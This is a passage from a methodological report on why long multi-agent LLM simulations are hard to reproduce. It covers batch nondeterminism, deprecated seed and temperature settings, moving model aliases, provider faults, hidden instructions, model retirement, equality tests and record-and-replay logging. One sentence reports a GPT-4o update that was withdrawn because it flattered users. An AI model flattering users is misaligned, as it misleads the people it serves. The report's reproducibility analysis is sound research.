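Batch invariance also does not guarantee the same output across different set-ups. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or software version may give a different result, even if each gives the same result every time. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, including the same model, software build, and type and number of graphics processors sharing the work, and only while its tuned settings stay fixed. A group that uses the same weights and seeds but runs the model on eight processors instead of the original team's four should not expect the same text.

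### What hosted providers let users set

Researchers who use a hosted model cannot turn on batch invariance themselves. At most, they can set a seed and a temperature, and providers have been removing both options.

OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in November 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and introduced a fingerprint, a code in each response that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. By November 2026, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* marked both as deprecated, which usually means that a company plans to remove a feature. The page still promises a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed but does not guarantee determinism. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. According to a user's post in the forum thread *Is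 the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that interface has no seed.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, describes its own seed parameter in nearly the same words. It also warns that responses are generally less deterministic when a request allows longer outputs. One would expect this if each additional token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens to resolve differently.

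OpenAI still lists a temperature setting between 0 and 2, but notes that support depends on the model. The developer mixaill76 lists OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 as rejecting both temperature and seed, possibly except GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. The list includes GPT-5-mini, so Akkil and colleagues may have had to use the default temperature for that model in Emergence World. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the developers of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers, advised users to leave the temperature unset until they had installed an update.

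Anthropic restricted its sampling settings in steps. Its *Release Notes* for August 2025 say that Claude Opus 4.1 accepts temperature or top_p (a related setting that excludes unlikely tokens), but not both. The model marketplace OpenRouter reports that the settings were removed with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit the settings, and some values produce an error. LiteLLM reports that any value other than the default produces an error in the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1.

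OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that requests to some Claude models through OpenRouter succeed without an error even though the temperature setting has no effect. A researcher could therefore set the temperature to zero, see no warning, and report that the agents ran at zero when they ran at the default. A reader who finds "temperature 0" in a paper on a recent hosted model should check whether the model supports that setting.

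Anthropic has also made it harder for an outsider to send the same request. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that a program sends back with the next turn, so that the model can build on them. These blocks work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If someone resends a logged conversation from any other account, the server by default silently drops the reasoning and processes the rest of the request.

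Google may be more permissive about temperature. A code sample in TanStack's guide *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* sets a temperature for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, TanStack is a software project unconnected with Google, and the sample doesn't show how Google treats the setting in newer models.

These withdrawals do limited harm to re-runs, which need fresh randomness anyway and can use the default temperature. They mostly affect exact re-execution, but a seed without a guarantee was never enough for that. Exact re-execution requires an open-weight model on a server the experimenter controls, with batch invariance turned on.

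### Variation measured at temperature zero

*MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents and tests it on 1,540 questions about long conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero. Over six repeats, the system answered between 1,199 and 1,212 questions correctly, or 77.9% to 78.7%. Li and colleagues suggest three sources for the difference: the provider's servers, borderline cases when the model writes memories or answers from long prompts, and borderline decisions by the model that marks the answers.

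The 13-question gap between the best and worst of the six identical repeats is small, but it is as large as some of the effects in the same paper. When Li and colleagues varied three settings of their system, most of the alternatives scored within 0.85 percentage points of the default, which is about the size of that gap. Scores on the smallest category, with 96 open-ended questions, varied much more across the repeats, from 43.8% to 50%. A simpler keyword search scored 50% in that category, compared with 43.8% for their system, but 43.8% was the lowest of the six repeats and another repeat also scored 50%. The apparent advantage of keyword search may only reflect an unlucky run.

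*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports wider variation for an agent that installs software projects and runs their tests. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, again at temperature zero, and made about 28 model calls per project. In three trials it succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of 112 projects, or between 69.6% and 77.7%. A version without its memory of past solutions succeeded on 72, 70 and 67. The worst trial with memory was still better than the best one without it, so the benefit of memory is visible despite the variation between trials.

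The swings are larger partly because the test is smaller. Each project counts for 0.9 percentage points, while each of the 1,540 questions counts for less than 0.1. But nine of 112 projects is also a much larger share than 13 of 1,540 questions. Installing software takes many steps that depend on one another, and Chen and colleagues note that network delays and other outside conditions can affect the result. These figures therefore show how much variation remains after a researcher sets the temperature to zero, not just how much rounding causes. Papers often take no further precautions.

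### From one call to a whole run

If each call has the same small chance q of leading to a different action, and the run has n calls, then

    chance of an exact repeat = (1 - q)^n

With a 0.1% chance per call, a run of 3,570 calls repeats exactly with probability 0.999^3570, or about 2.8%.

| Calls in the run | Chance of an exact repeat if q = 0.1% | Chance of an exact repeat if q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
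| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,570 | 2.8% | 70% |
| 8,640 (the village up to the end of day 6) | 0.02% | 42% |

To have an even chance of repeating 3,570 calls, a researcher would need to bring the risk down to about one call in 5,150.

The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, but it is not obviously too high. In the maths test by Xin and colleagues, the final answer changed with the load on 1.2% of problems for one model and 2.5% for the other. Those figures count any change across three runs, and a maths answer takes more steps than a decision about lunch, so they can't be used directly as a per-call rate for agents. If the rate were 1.2% per call, a run of 100 calls would repeat exactly only 30% of the time.

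In most real calls, one action is much more likely than the others, but in a few, the top actions are almost equally likely. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a test of scientific prediction, reports that variation was also concentrated in a few whole tasks. When one model was run five more times on each of 29 tasks, four tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between repeats. If a run contains even one call in which two actions are equally likely, it has at most a 50% chance of repeating exactly, however stable its other calls are.

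### How a small difference spreads, or fades

Once agent 7 has taken two meals in one run and one meal in another, the later prompts differ between the two runs. Seeds and batch invariance can't remove this difference, because they make outputs repeatable only when the prompt is the same. On long runs, changing a single number in a prompt can produce a different answer, even on a perfectly repeatable server.

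A difference can also spread even when the agent acts the same way in both runs. Suppose agent 7 takes one meal on day 2 in both runs, but writes "agent 2 took an extra meal" to its memory in one and "agent 2 is greedy" in the other. The store holds the same number of meals in both, and comparing only the actions would show no difference. On day 4 the village votes on whether to punish greed. The harness retrieves the second wording but not the first, so agent 7 votes for punishment in only one of the runs. The other agents then remember the vote. A calculation based only on actions can therefore overstate the chance that two runs stay the same. In the maths test, the text changed between 24 and 30 times as often as the answer, and in an agent experiment much of that text would go into memory or messages.

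Many of these differences don't affect the result. The harness turns an agent's text into a limited set of actions, so ten different ways of asking for one meal all have the same effect on the store. An agent can also reach the same goal by different routes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) studied agents that operate programs through the screen and found at least one wrong turn or loop in 51% of 1,294 successful attempts. An overall score can also stay steady while the results on individual tasks change. *GameLogicBench* (2026) gave coding agents the same tasks three times. With Qwen-3.8-Max, the agent's overall score varied by only about four percentage points between attempts, but it solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once and only 27.8% all three times.

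Limits in the environment can have the same effect. If the ten villagers take about 20 meals a day between them, the store of 120 runs out around day 6, whichever agents take the most. Two runs could differ in almost every action and still run out of food at the same time. Similarly, in the ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues, the agents always settled on a few partners, but the partners they chose often differed between worlds.

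Other outcomes depend on a single close decision. If the villagers decide by one vote on day 2 to ration themselves to one meal each, the store could last almost twice as long as it would without rationing. A near-tie between two tokens in one agent's reply could then decide whether the village runs out of food in the first week.

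## When the model changes or disappears

Batching and rounding make a hosted model's answers vary even when its provider changes nothing. During a run of several days, the provider may also replace the model, change how it runs, add instructions the researcher never sees, or withdraw the model. The table shows how each event would affect a 15-day run if it happened on day 8.

| Event | What the researcher can see | What happens to the run |
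|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias (a name that it can reassign at any time) to a new version | Often an entry in a public change log, sometimes a new version name in the responses | A different model takes over the agents and reads memories that the old one wrote |
| A snapshot (a dated, supposedly fixed version) keeps its name, but the serving stack changes or develops a fault | Usually nothing, unless the provider later publishes an incident report | Some responses change, perhaps for only some of the agents |
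| The provider adds or alters hidden instructions or filters | Usually nothing, apart from odd refusals or topics | Agents react to text that is missing from the log |
| The provider retires the model | A notice days to months ahead, then errors or a switch to a successor | The run stops, or continues on another model |

### Names that move

The Chinese company DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat to a new version five times in 2025, according to its public *Change Log*. Two of these changes came on 22 and 29 September. A 15-day run that started on 20 September and requested deepseek-chat throughout would have used three models: V3.1 for two days, V3.1-Terminus for a week and V3.2-Exp for the rest.

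The versions can differ a lot. When deepseek-chat moved to a new version in March 2025, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6% to 59.4%. The model can also change when its name includes a version number. In July 2026 DeepSeek retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash without changing the name, and since September the name has pointed to a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

Some undated model names stay with one version. Google Cloud, for example, lists a single version of claude-sonnet-4-6, released on 17 February 2026. But OpenAI's undated gpt-5-mini is an alias, and the snapshot is named gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. Researchers therefore have to look up what the provider promises about a name, because they can't reliably tell from the name itself whether the version will stay the same.

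The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become much worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%. The June version put formatting marks around its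 code, which stopped the programs from running, so the drop is little evidence that the code itself was worse.

The objections don't undermine the main finding that the behaviour changed greatly within three months. For an agent experiment, a change in behaviour can matter as much as a loss of ability. If a new version wraps its tool requests in formatting marks and the harness cannot read them, agents' requests to eat will fail and they will go hungry. But Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions that OpenAI released separately, so their study shows what happens when an alias moves. It provides no evidence that a snapshot changes while its name stays the same.

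### Faults behind an unchanged name

Faults in a provider's service can change a model's outputs while its name stays the same, as happened with Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published that September, described three overlapping faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected the step that picks the most probable tokens, so the software sometimes dropped the top one.

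The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. At those two rates, a run of 3,570 calls would have about 29 or 571 affected responses. These would probably be spread unevenly across the agents, because a conversation that had reached the wrong kind of server was likely to return to it. One agent might have had a faulty model for days while the others had a sound one, and a researcher could easily have mistaken the difference for personality.

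Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problems quickly, and users' complaints were confusing because the faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates. An outsider with one run had little chance of working out what was happening. A researcher who kept time-stamped responses can use the postmortem to check afterwards whether the run overlapped with the faults.

OpenAI has promised that for pinned model snapshots, "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes this promise and notes that nobody has yet shown how far it holds in practice. Even a provider acting in good faith can have a bug, and none of Anthropic's three faults was intentional.

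### Text that the researcher did not write

A provider can put its own instructions in front of a customer's prompt. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, when xAI serves that model through its own interface, it adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy and filters incoming requests. Neither the reminder nor the filtering would appear in the harness's log. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model in Emergence World, builds on Grok 4 Fast, so its agents may also have received a safety reminder that is missing from the published prompts.

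A fixed block of text does little harm to a comparison between two conditions, because both get it, but it becomes a problem if the provider edits it partway through the experiment. In May 2025, xAI reported that someone had changed the instructions of its Grok bot on the social network X without permission, after which the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This happened in a consumer product, not the interface researchers use, and people noticed because the topic was so strange. In a simulated town, an added instruction to avoid conflict would be much harder to spot, because its effect might look like the emergence of peaceful norms.

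Some services return more information that researchers can log. In November 2026, DeepSeek introduced an optional safety check that returns a marker when it refuses a request, so researchers can distinguish the filter's refusals from the model's. On the same day, the company began to offer web search and page reading inside its model service. The service assembles part of the prompt itself when it runs these tools, so a researcher who wants a complete record of what the agents read would do better to run the search in the harness and paste the results into the prompt.

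If the input token count that a provider reports for the same test prompt rises from one day to the next, the provider may have added hidden text. This check works only if the count includes that text.

### Retirement, by error message or by redirection

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw a preview model with only about two weeks' notice. These periods are long enough to finish a 15-day run, but short compared with the time before an outsider tries to repeat the experiment.

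Requests to an Anthropic model fail with an error after its retirement date. The failure is hard to miss if the harness handles the error properly. But if the village's harness recorded each failed call as a turn in which the agent did nothing, withdrawals would stop, the store would stay at 69 meals, and a careless researcher could report that the agents had suddenly begun to show restraint.

xAI and Google now often redirect requests to another model, which keeps customers' programs working and makes the change easier to miss. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for Grok 4.1 Fast have gone to Grok 4.3 since that day. The first sign of it might be the bill. OpenRouter's *xAI* page lists Grok 4.1 Fast at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, while Grok 4.3 costs $1.25 and $2.50.

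Within a year, Google seems to have gone from shutting old models off to redirecting their requests to other models. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shut-down model as "completely turned off". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints the company's announcements, reports that since 1 December 2026 requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google also announced on 1 December that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. A 15-day run on Argon that starts on 5 December will therefore switch to Carbon on day 11 unless the researcher has read the notice and planned around it.

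### Emergence World's models in December 2026

Only part of the Emergence World study could still run on its original models in early December 2026.

| Model | Released | Retirement notice | Shutdown | State on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | None | Not before 17 February 2027 | Available |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | By 8 May 2026 at the latest | 15 May 2026 | Retired; Grok 4.3 answers to its name |
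| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 17 December 2025 | None found | None found | Probably available |
| GPT-5-mini | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Available for six more days |

Gemini's release date comes from the research group Epoch AI, and GPT-5-mini's comes from its snapshot name. Grok's notice date is inferred from GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026), which announced on 8 May that another model in xAI's batch would be retired on 15 May. GitHub had brought that date forward because of xAI's decision. Some customers may have heard earlier.

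The status of Gemini 3 Flash is less certain than that of the other models. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone told Vu_Thanh_Tung that the model had no shutdown date and that preview models get at least two weeks' notice. Google's announcements between 27 October and 3 December do not mention the model. However, in Rinkesh's *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a user reported errors from the model in the summer, and someone replied recommending a newer one.

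Emergence AI announced its results on 14 May, according to the technology site KOCPC. The next day, xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the four models, so it was already unavailable through xAI's interface when the paper appeared in June. That rules out an exact re-run of either the Grok world or the mixed world through the vendors' own services, and the argument about normative drift depends on comparing the two. GPT-5-mini will soon be retired too. A re-run that started on 5 December would lose the model on day 7, which might just be long enough, since all the agents in the original world died within seven days.

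Other hosts sometimes retire a model on a different date from its developer. Oracle offered Grok 4.1 Fast from January (*Use xAI Grok 4.1 Fast in OCI Generative AI*, 2026) and may have kept it longer than xAI did. A host can also drop a model first. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.6 for removal from most plans of its Copilot programming assistant on 1 September, although Anthropic still serves it. A replicator should try several hosts before giving up, and then test whether they serve the same model.

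Naming a retired model's closest successor, as Akkil and colleagues promised to do, only partly solves the problem, because the recommended successor can change. A developer's question in the forum thread *Clarification needed* shows that OpenAI first recommended replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4 mini. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Terra. Two groups that followed the official advice a few months apart would have run different models, but both could have reported a re-run on the recommended successor.

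### Testing whether a model has changed

A researcher can check whether a model has changed by sending it a fixed set of test prompts before, during and after a run. Because answers vary even when the model stays the same, the researcher has to collect many answers to each prompt and compare their distributions between days, using a two-sample test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this approach for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. They wanted to know whether companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models really serve the model that Meta released. They sampled answers to the same prompts from Meta's weights and from each company's service, then measured how far apart the two sets were. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares two answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. It then combines the averages:

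    MMD² = average similarity of pairs within sample A
         + average similarity of pairs within sample B
         - 2 × average similarity of pairs with one answer from each

If both samples come from the same distribution, an answer from A should resemble answers from B about as much as it resembles other answers from A, and the result should be close to zero. To find out how large a result chance alone could produce, the researcher pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recomputes the result for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a result at least as large as the one from the original samples.

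This test can miss a change when the samples are small. Suppose the test prompt asks a villager how many meals it wants. Before the run, seven of ten answers are "one" and three are "two". On day 8, three are "one" and seven are "two". Identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0. Within each sample, 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 0.533. Between the samples, 42 of 100 pairs match, or 0.42. MMD² is therefore 0.533 + 0.533 - 2 × 0.42, or about 0.23. About 18% of random divisions of the 20 answers into two groups of ten give a value at least that large, so the test would not report a change, even though the villager now asks for two meals more than twice as often. With 30 answers on each side in the same proportions, only about 0.4% of divisions do, and the test would detect the change.

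Real tests use many prompts, which makes altered models easier to detect. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a threshold that allows false alarms 5% of the time, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test detected a range of altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. The alterations included storing the weights with less precision and training the model further. When they applied the test to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from Meta's weights.

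Daily checks need a stricter threshold. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, fifteen tests have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if the model never changes. Dividing the 5% by 15 gives each test a threshold of about 0.33% and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but each test then needs more answers to detect a real change as reliably. The number of calls is tolerable, since 25 prompts with ten answers each make 250 calls per day, compared with the village's 1,440.

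A researcher should test with a few real prompts saved from a pilot run instead of trivia questions, because some faults affect only long prompts or particular tools. It also makes sense to spread the calls over the day, since server load affects the answers, and to compare the actions that the harness extracts as well as the text. A change in wording may have no effect on the simulated village, but one extra formatting mark may keep the harness from recognizing the agents' actions, so that none of them can eat.

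Checking only before and after the run would miss a change that the provider makes and reverses in between. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered its users. Daily checks would probably have caught that change, but not a fault like Anthropic's at its early rate of 0.8% of requests, when a check with 250 calls would contain about two bad answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates ways to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, also reports that tests based on text alone struggle when the provider substitutes it for only some requests.

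Researchers who forgot to send test prompts may still be able to identify the model from the ordinary prompts and answers in their log. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second language model reads each exchange, and a simple classifier uses that model's internal activity to estimate which of 100 known models wrote the answer. The method then combines the evidence from many answers. It identified the right model 50.4% of the time from one answer and 96.2% of the time from 100 answers.

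The remaining errors all fell within model families, so the method might confuse two versions of the same model, which a replicator needs to tell apart when a snapshot changes. It can also choose only among models it has already seen. Liu and colleagues assume that the choice of prompts doesn't depend on which model is answering, but in an agent experiment it does, because later prompts contain the model's own earlier words. The method is better suited to catching a switch from Grok to a different company's model than to catching an unannounced update to Grok.

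To learn whether a difference matters for the experiment, a researcher has to repeat at least part of the run with each version, because neither kind of test can show this.

### Ways to protect a result

Pinning a snapshot is the simplest precaution, and it removes the risk that an alias will start pointing to a different model. It doesn't protect against faults, hidden instructions or retirement. Providers can also remove the settings around a model. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so a program that sets a temperature has to keep using an older version, even for a model that is still available.

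If the claim compares two conditions, running both on the same days gives better protection. Suppose a notice about rationing makes the village's food last nine days instead of six. With a newer version of the model, it lasts 11 days instead of eight. The notice adds three days with either version. But if the researcher tests the village without the notice in March and the one with it in May, after the alias has moved, the notice will appear to add five days. Starting the two villages together and alternating their calls exposes both to the same changes.

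Pairing works only if both conditions use the same provider. Emergence AI appears to have run its five worlds at the same time, but a fault at Anthropic would have affected only the Claude world and two agents in the mixed world. Pairing also doesn't help with a claim about one long run, such as the day on which a population collapsed.

Open-weight models offer the strongest protection, because a researcher can keep the files and publish their checksums, as Alisch and colleagues did. The weights can also remain available after the developer's service ends. DeepSeek offered its V3.2-Speciale model through a temporary address that expired on 15 December 2025, but Microsoft's catalogue still listed the model in May 2026. Microsoft's *DeepSeek* page also lists V3-0324, V3.1 and V3.2 under separate names, although DeepSeek once served each of them as deepseek-chat.

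Researchers should archive the template that formats the conversation as well as a checksum for the weights, because the same V3.1 weights can reason at length or answer directly depending on the template. Researchers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company have the same problems as with a closed one, at least until they download the files and run them. The 11 services that failed Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test all hosted open-weight models.

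Providers' promises to preserve old models are of limited use for replication. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term, which keeps a future re-run possible, but for now only Anthropic could carry it out. It hopes to make past models available to the public again "at some point". OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, by arrangement with its sales team. That might suit a large company, but a small university group probably wouldn't pay for it to check somebody else's simulation.

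### When no open model will do

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which is a good objection to relying on them. In August 2026 DeepSeek described its new vision model's agent abilities as close to those of Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had already released Opus 5. Some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and companies deploy closed models widely, so people have reason to ask how closed models in particular behave. An experiment restricted to models that researchers can archive would not answer that question.

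An open model can't simply replace a closed one either, because Alisch and colleagues found that the same set-up can give very different results on different models. If a group re-ran the Grok world on an open-weight model and all ten agents survived, the group would learn something about that model but almost nothing about Grok 4.1 Fast.

The sensible choice of model depends on the claim. Researchers studying how a voting rule or a memory system affects a group can usually use an open-weight model, or at least repeat the main comparison on one. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) tested a program that tracks what an agent should believe about a partly hidden situation, then repeated the test on an open-weight model and published the logs. Their tasks are much shorter than a 15-day simulation, but the same approach would work for a simulated small town.

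No model that can be archived can substitute for Grok 4.1 Fast in testing a claim about how Grok 4.1 Fast behaves. Researchers who make such a claim have to do most of the checking themselves while the model still exists, by running the experiment several times and keeping every response. They could also invite another group to repeat the experiment before publication. Waiting until the paper is out may be too late, because Grok 4.1 Fast was retired less than six months after its release.

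### A market experiment on a retired alias

In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026), Niu, Li and colleagues show how much an experiment can preserve even after its model name is gone. They built five simulated stock markets with ten agents in each. Each trading day, the agents saw a target price described as an external reference and were not told to follow it. The market price moved towards the target in every market, whether the target followed the real price history or its mirror image, and whether or not the agents also read the news.

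The agents ran on deepseek-chat at a temperature of 0.9 without a seed. Niu and colleagues say that this name is a rolling alias, that DeepSeek's responses did not show the version, and that they did not record one. They warn that a later re-run may not use the same weights. The alias had probably stopped working before the paper appeared in November. DeepSeek had announced that the name would end on 24 July, and the tracker *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)* listed it as retired in September.

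This affects some of the results more than others. The target raised the score for following it from 0.61 to 0.92 in one comparison, and all 20 comparisons for individual markets went in the same direction. To produce that, a version change would have to be very large and coincide closely with the change in conditions. The effect of news is much smaller. The gap between the scores for the real and mirrored targets rose from 0.034 without news to 0.049 with it, and a version change could account for the difference if the two sets of runs used different versions of deepseek-chat.

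The disclosure is unusually useful because Niu and colleagues also released every prompt and response, the settings of each run, and a list that connects the reported numbers to the runs behind them. If the responses carry dates, a reader can look up each date in DeepSeek's change log and see whether the conditions were comparable. If they don't, a reader could send some of the archived prompts to the DeepSeek versions whose weights are available, using the same sampling settings, and test which version's answers best match the originals. Closely related versions are difficult to tell apart, but each run contains at least 3,570 responses to compare. Once readers know the version, they can re-run the experiment on the original weights.

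## Recording a run so that others can replay it

Niu and colleagues lost the name of their model but kept every prompt and response, so readers can still check much of what they reported. A simulated town with live news, web searches and a human operator needs a fuller record, and researchers can save most of it only during the run. Someone else can use a complete record to reconstruct the run without calling the model. If they also have saved copies of the whole simulated world, they can restart the run from a chosen moment and see whether events unfold the same way.

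### What enters a run besides the model

A publisher may rewrite a web page the day after an agent reads it. The log therefore needs to include the text the agent received, not just the page's address, along with the search query and the results in their original order. It also needs to include any news and weather data the agent received.

Researchers can also collect articles and pages before the run and release them to the agents on a schedule. This makes the world less realistic, but a second group can then give its own agents the same inputs. As Khatchadourian points out, a fixed list of recorded answers is not enough for a new run, because the agents may ask different questions. Researchers have to decide beforehand what happens when an agent requests a page that nobody saved. The harness can report the page as unavailable, which limits what the agents can read, or fetch it live and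 mark the entry, which can expose them to news from after the original run.

Time and turn order also need recording. The Concordia Simulation Builder, a United Nations University tool for setting up agent simulations through a web form, has options that let a language model decide how much time passes and which agent acts next. With these options, time and turn order are model outputs like any other. Even without them, turn order can depend on how quickly the servers respond. In the worlds of Alisch and colleagues, a notification could start an agent's turn, so a slow server response for one agent could change which agent replied first to another.

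The harness belongs in the archive because logs record only the rules that the agents happened to trigger. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) describe rebuilding Emergence World without its engine, which is not public. They worked from the released prompts and the tool-call logs, which the project's page listed as "Coming Soon" in June and Emergence AI has since released. The original paper mentions 20 types of relationship between agents but names only four. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found 14 in the logs and two more in the documentation, leaving four unidentified. They asked the company for the engine on 30 October and had received no answer when they finished their paper a month later.

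### A retry that looks like greed

Suppose agent 7 in the invented village asks for two meals at noon on day 3, when the store holds 71 meals. The harness withdraws them, but the confirmation gets lost. After 30 seconds the harness tries again, withdraws two more meals and receives a confirmation, leaving 67 in the store.

If the log records only the final answer, it shows one request for two meals and a drop of four meals. Agent 8 sees 67 meals in its prompt and tells the others that agent 7 takes more than it admits. On day 4 the village votes to punish agent 7. A researcher reading the messages would find hoarding, an accusation and a new norm against greed, although agent 7 asked for two meals and believed it had received two.

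*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested this kind of fault on agents from three model families. When an action succeeds but its response is lost, the agent cannot tell whether repeating the action is safe, and a better model could not tell from the same information either. Interfaces that gave agents more information about the effects of their actions, or protected against repeats, reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. In the village, the harness could number each withdrawal so that the store ignores a second copy. The log should still include both attempts.

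Failed model calls can also make agents look passive. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models played the board game Diplomacy, and the harness gave each model 30 seconds to respond before trying again. If the retry also failed, the model's units held their positions or, during negotiations, the model sent no message. Without a record of these failures, readers could mistake timeouts from an overloaded server for cautious play.

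Changing the code partway through a run can produce a false trend. In another version of the village, the agents ask for 25 meals a day, but the parser rejects numbers written as words, so they receive only 15. At the start of day 4, an operator notices and fixes the parser. Consumption rises to 25 meals a day, and the store of 120 meals runs out at the end of day 6. A chart of withdrawals would seem to show the agents growing greedier halfway through the run, even though they asked for the same amount every day.

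To prevent such mistakes, every patch, restart and operator message should have its own entry in the same sequence as the agents' actions. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a program for running agents that already logs changes to an agent's rules as events. Hyland-Wood and colleagues published a dated list of the changes they made after registering their plans, with the reason for each and what they knew when they decided on it. Recording what they knew is important because an operator who relaxes a rule after seeing agents starve is reacting to the result.

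### Record and replay

The harness should send every outside request through a recorder, including model and tool calls, clock readings, and draws from the random-number generator.

    Record mode
      save the starting state and the code version
      for each outside request, including every retry:
          add 1 to the position n
          store n, the time and the exact request
          send the request
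          store the response or error, then pass it to the harness

    Replay mode
      restore the starting state and the code version
      for each outside request:
          add 1 to the position n
          if the request differs from stored request n: stop and report n
          otherwise return stored response n
      at the end, check that no stored entries remain
      compare the final state with the recorded one

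The recorder stores each request before sending it, so the record survives a crash. It also stores the request's position in the run, because agents often send the same request twice and receive different answers, and looking up answers by wording alone would return the same one both times. When agents act at the same time, the rules may allow several orders. SymTrace, the recording software described in *Repair or Resample*, therefore saves the order that occurred and checks each request against it.

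Looser matching misses some errors. Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's (2026) tool for testing changes to agent software, counts how often the program uses each recorded function, so it detects a missing withdrawal but not two withdrawals in the wrong order. It also cannot control a call that the programmer forgot to mark, which runs live. Nakajima's program has a permissive mode, which makes a fresh call when a request has changed, and a strict mode, which stops at the first difference. A routine that reads the computer's clock directly would pass in permissive mode and fail in strict mode. Someone checking a published result needs strict mode, because a permissive replay can turn into a new experiment without warning.

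A successful replay shows that the log and the harness produce the reported history. It does not show that the model would respond the same way again, or even that a model wrote the responses, since someone could invent 15 days of requests for food and the resulting log would still replay perfectly.

Replay software often reproduces the model's responses but not everything else the run depended on. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten recorded scenarios, and the replay contacted no live model in any of them. But only two of the ten tool-using workloads ran to the end, because NovaFabric did not yet supply the recorded tool responses. A long-running simulated town uses tools at almost every turn, so a replay with this gap would fail early in the run.

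A partial replay can test a suspected bug. Chawla and Koul's method returns recorded responses for some calls and runs new code for others. They tried it on six small recorded incidents, such as a refund of the wrong amount, with programmed stand-ins for the models. In all six, the test failed with the faulty code and passed with the corrected code. In the village, the method could run a corrected store against agent 7's original request and show a balance of 69 instead of 67. Agent 8's next prompt would then differ from the recorded one, so no stored response would match it. To learn what would have happened in the village without the bug, a researcher has to let the model continue from that point.

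### Restarting from a saved moment

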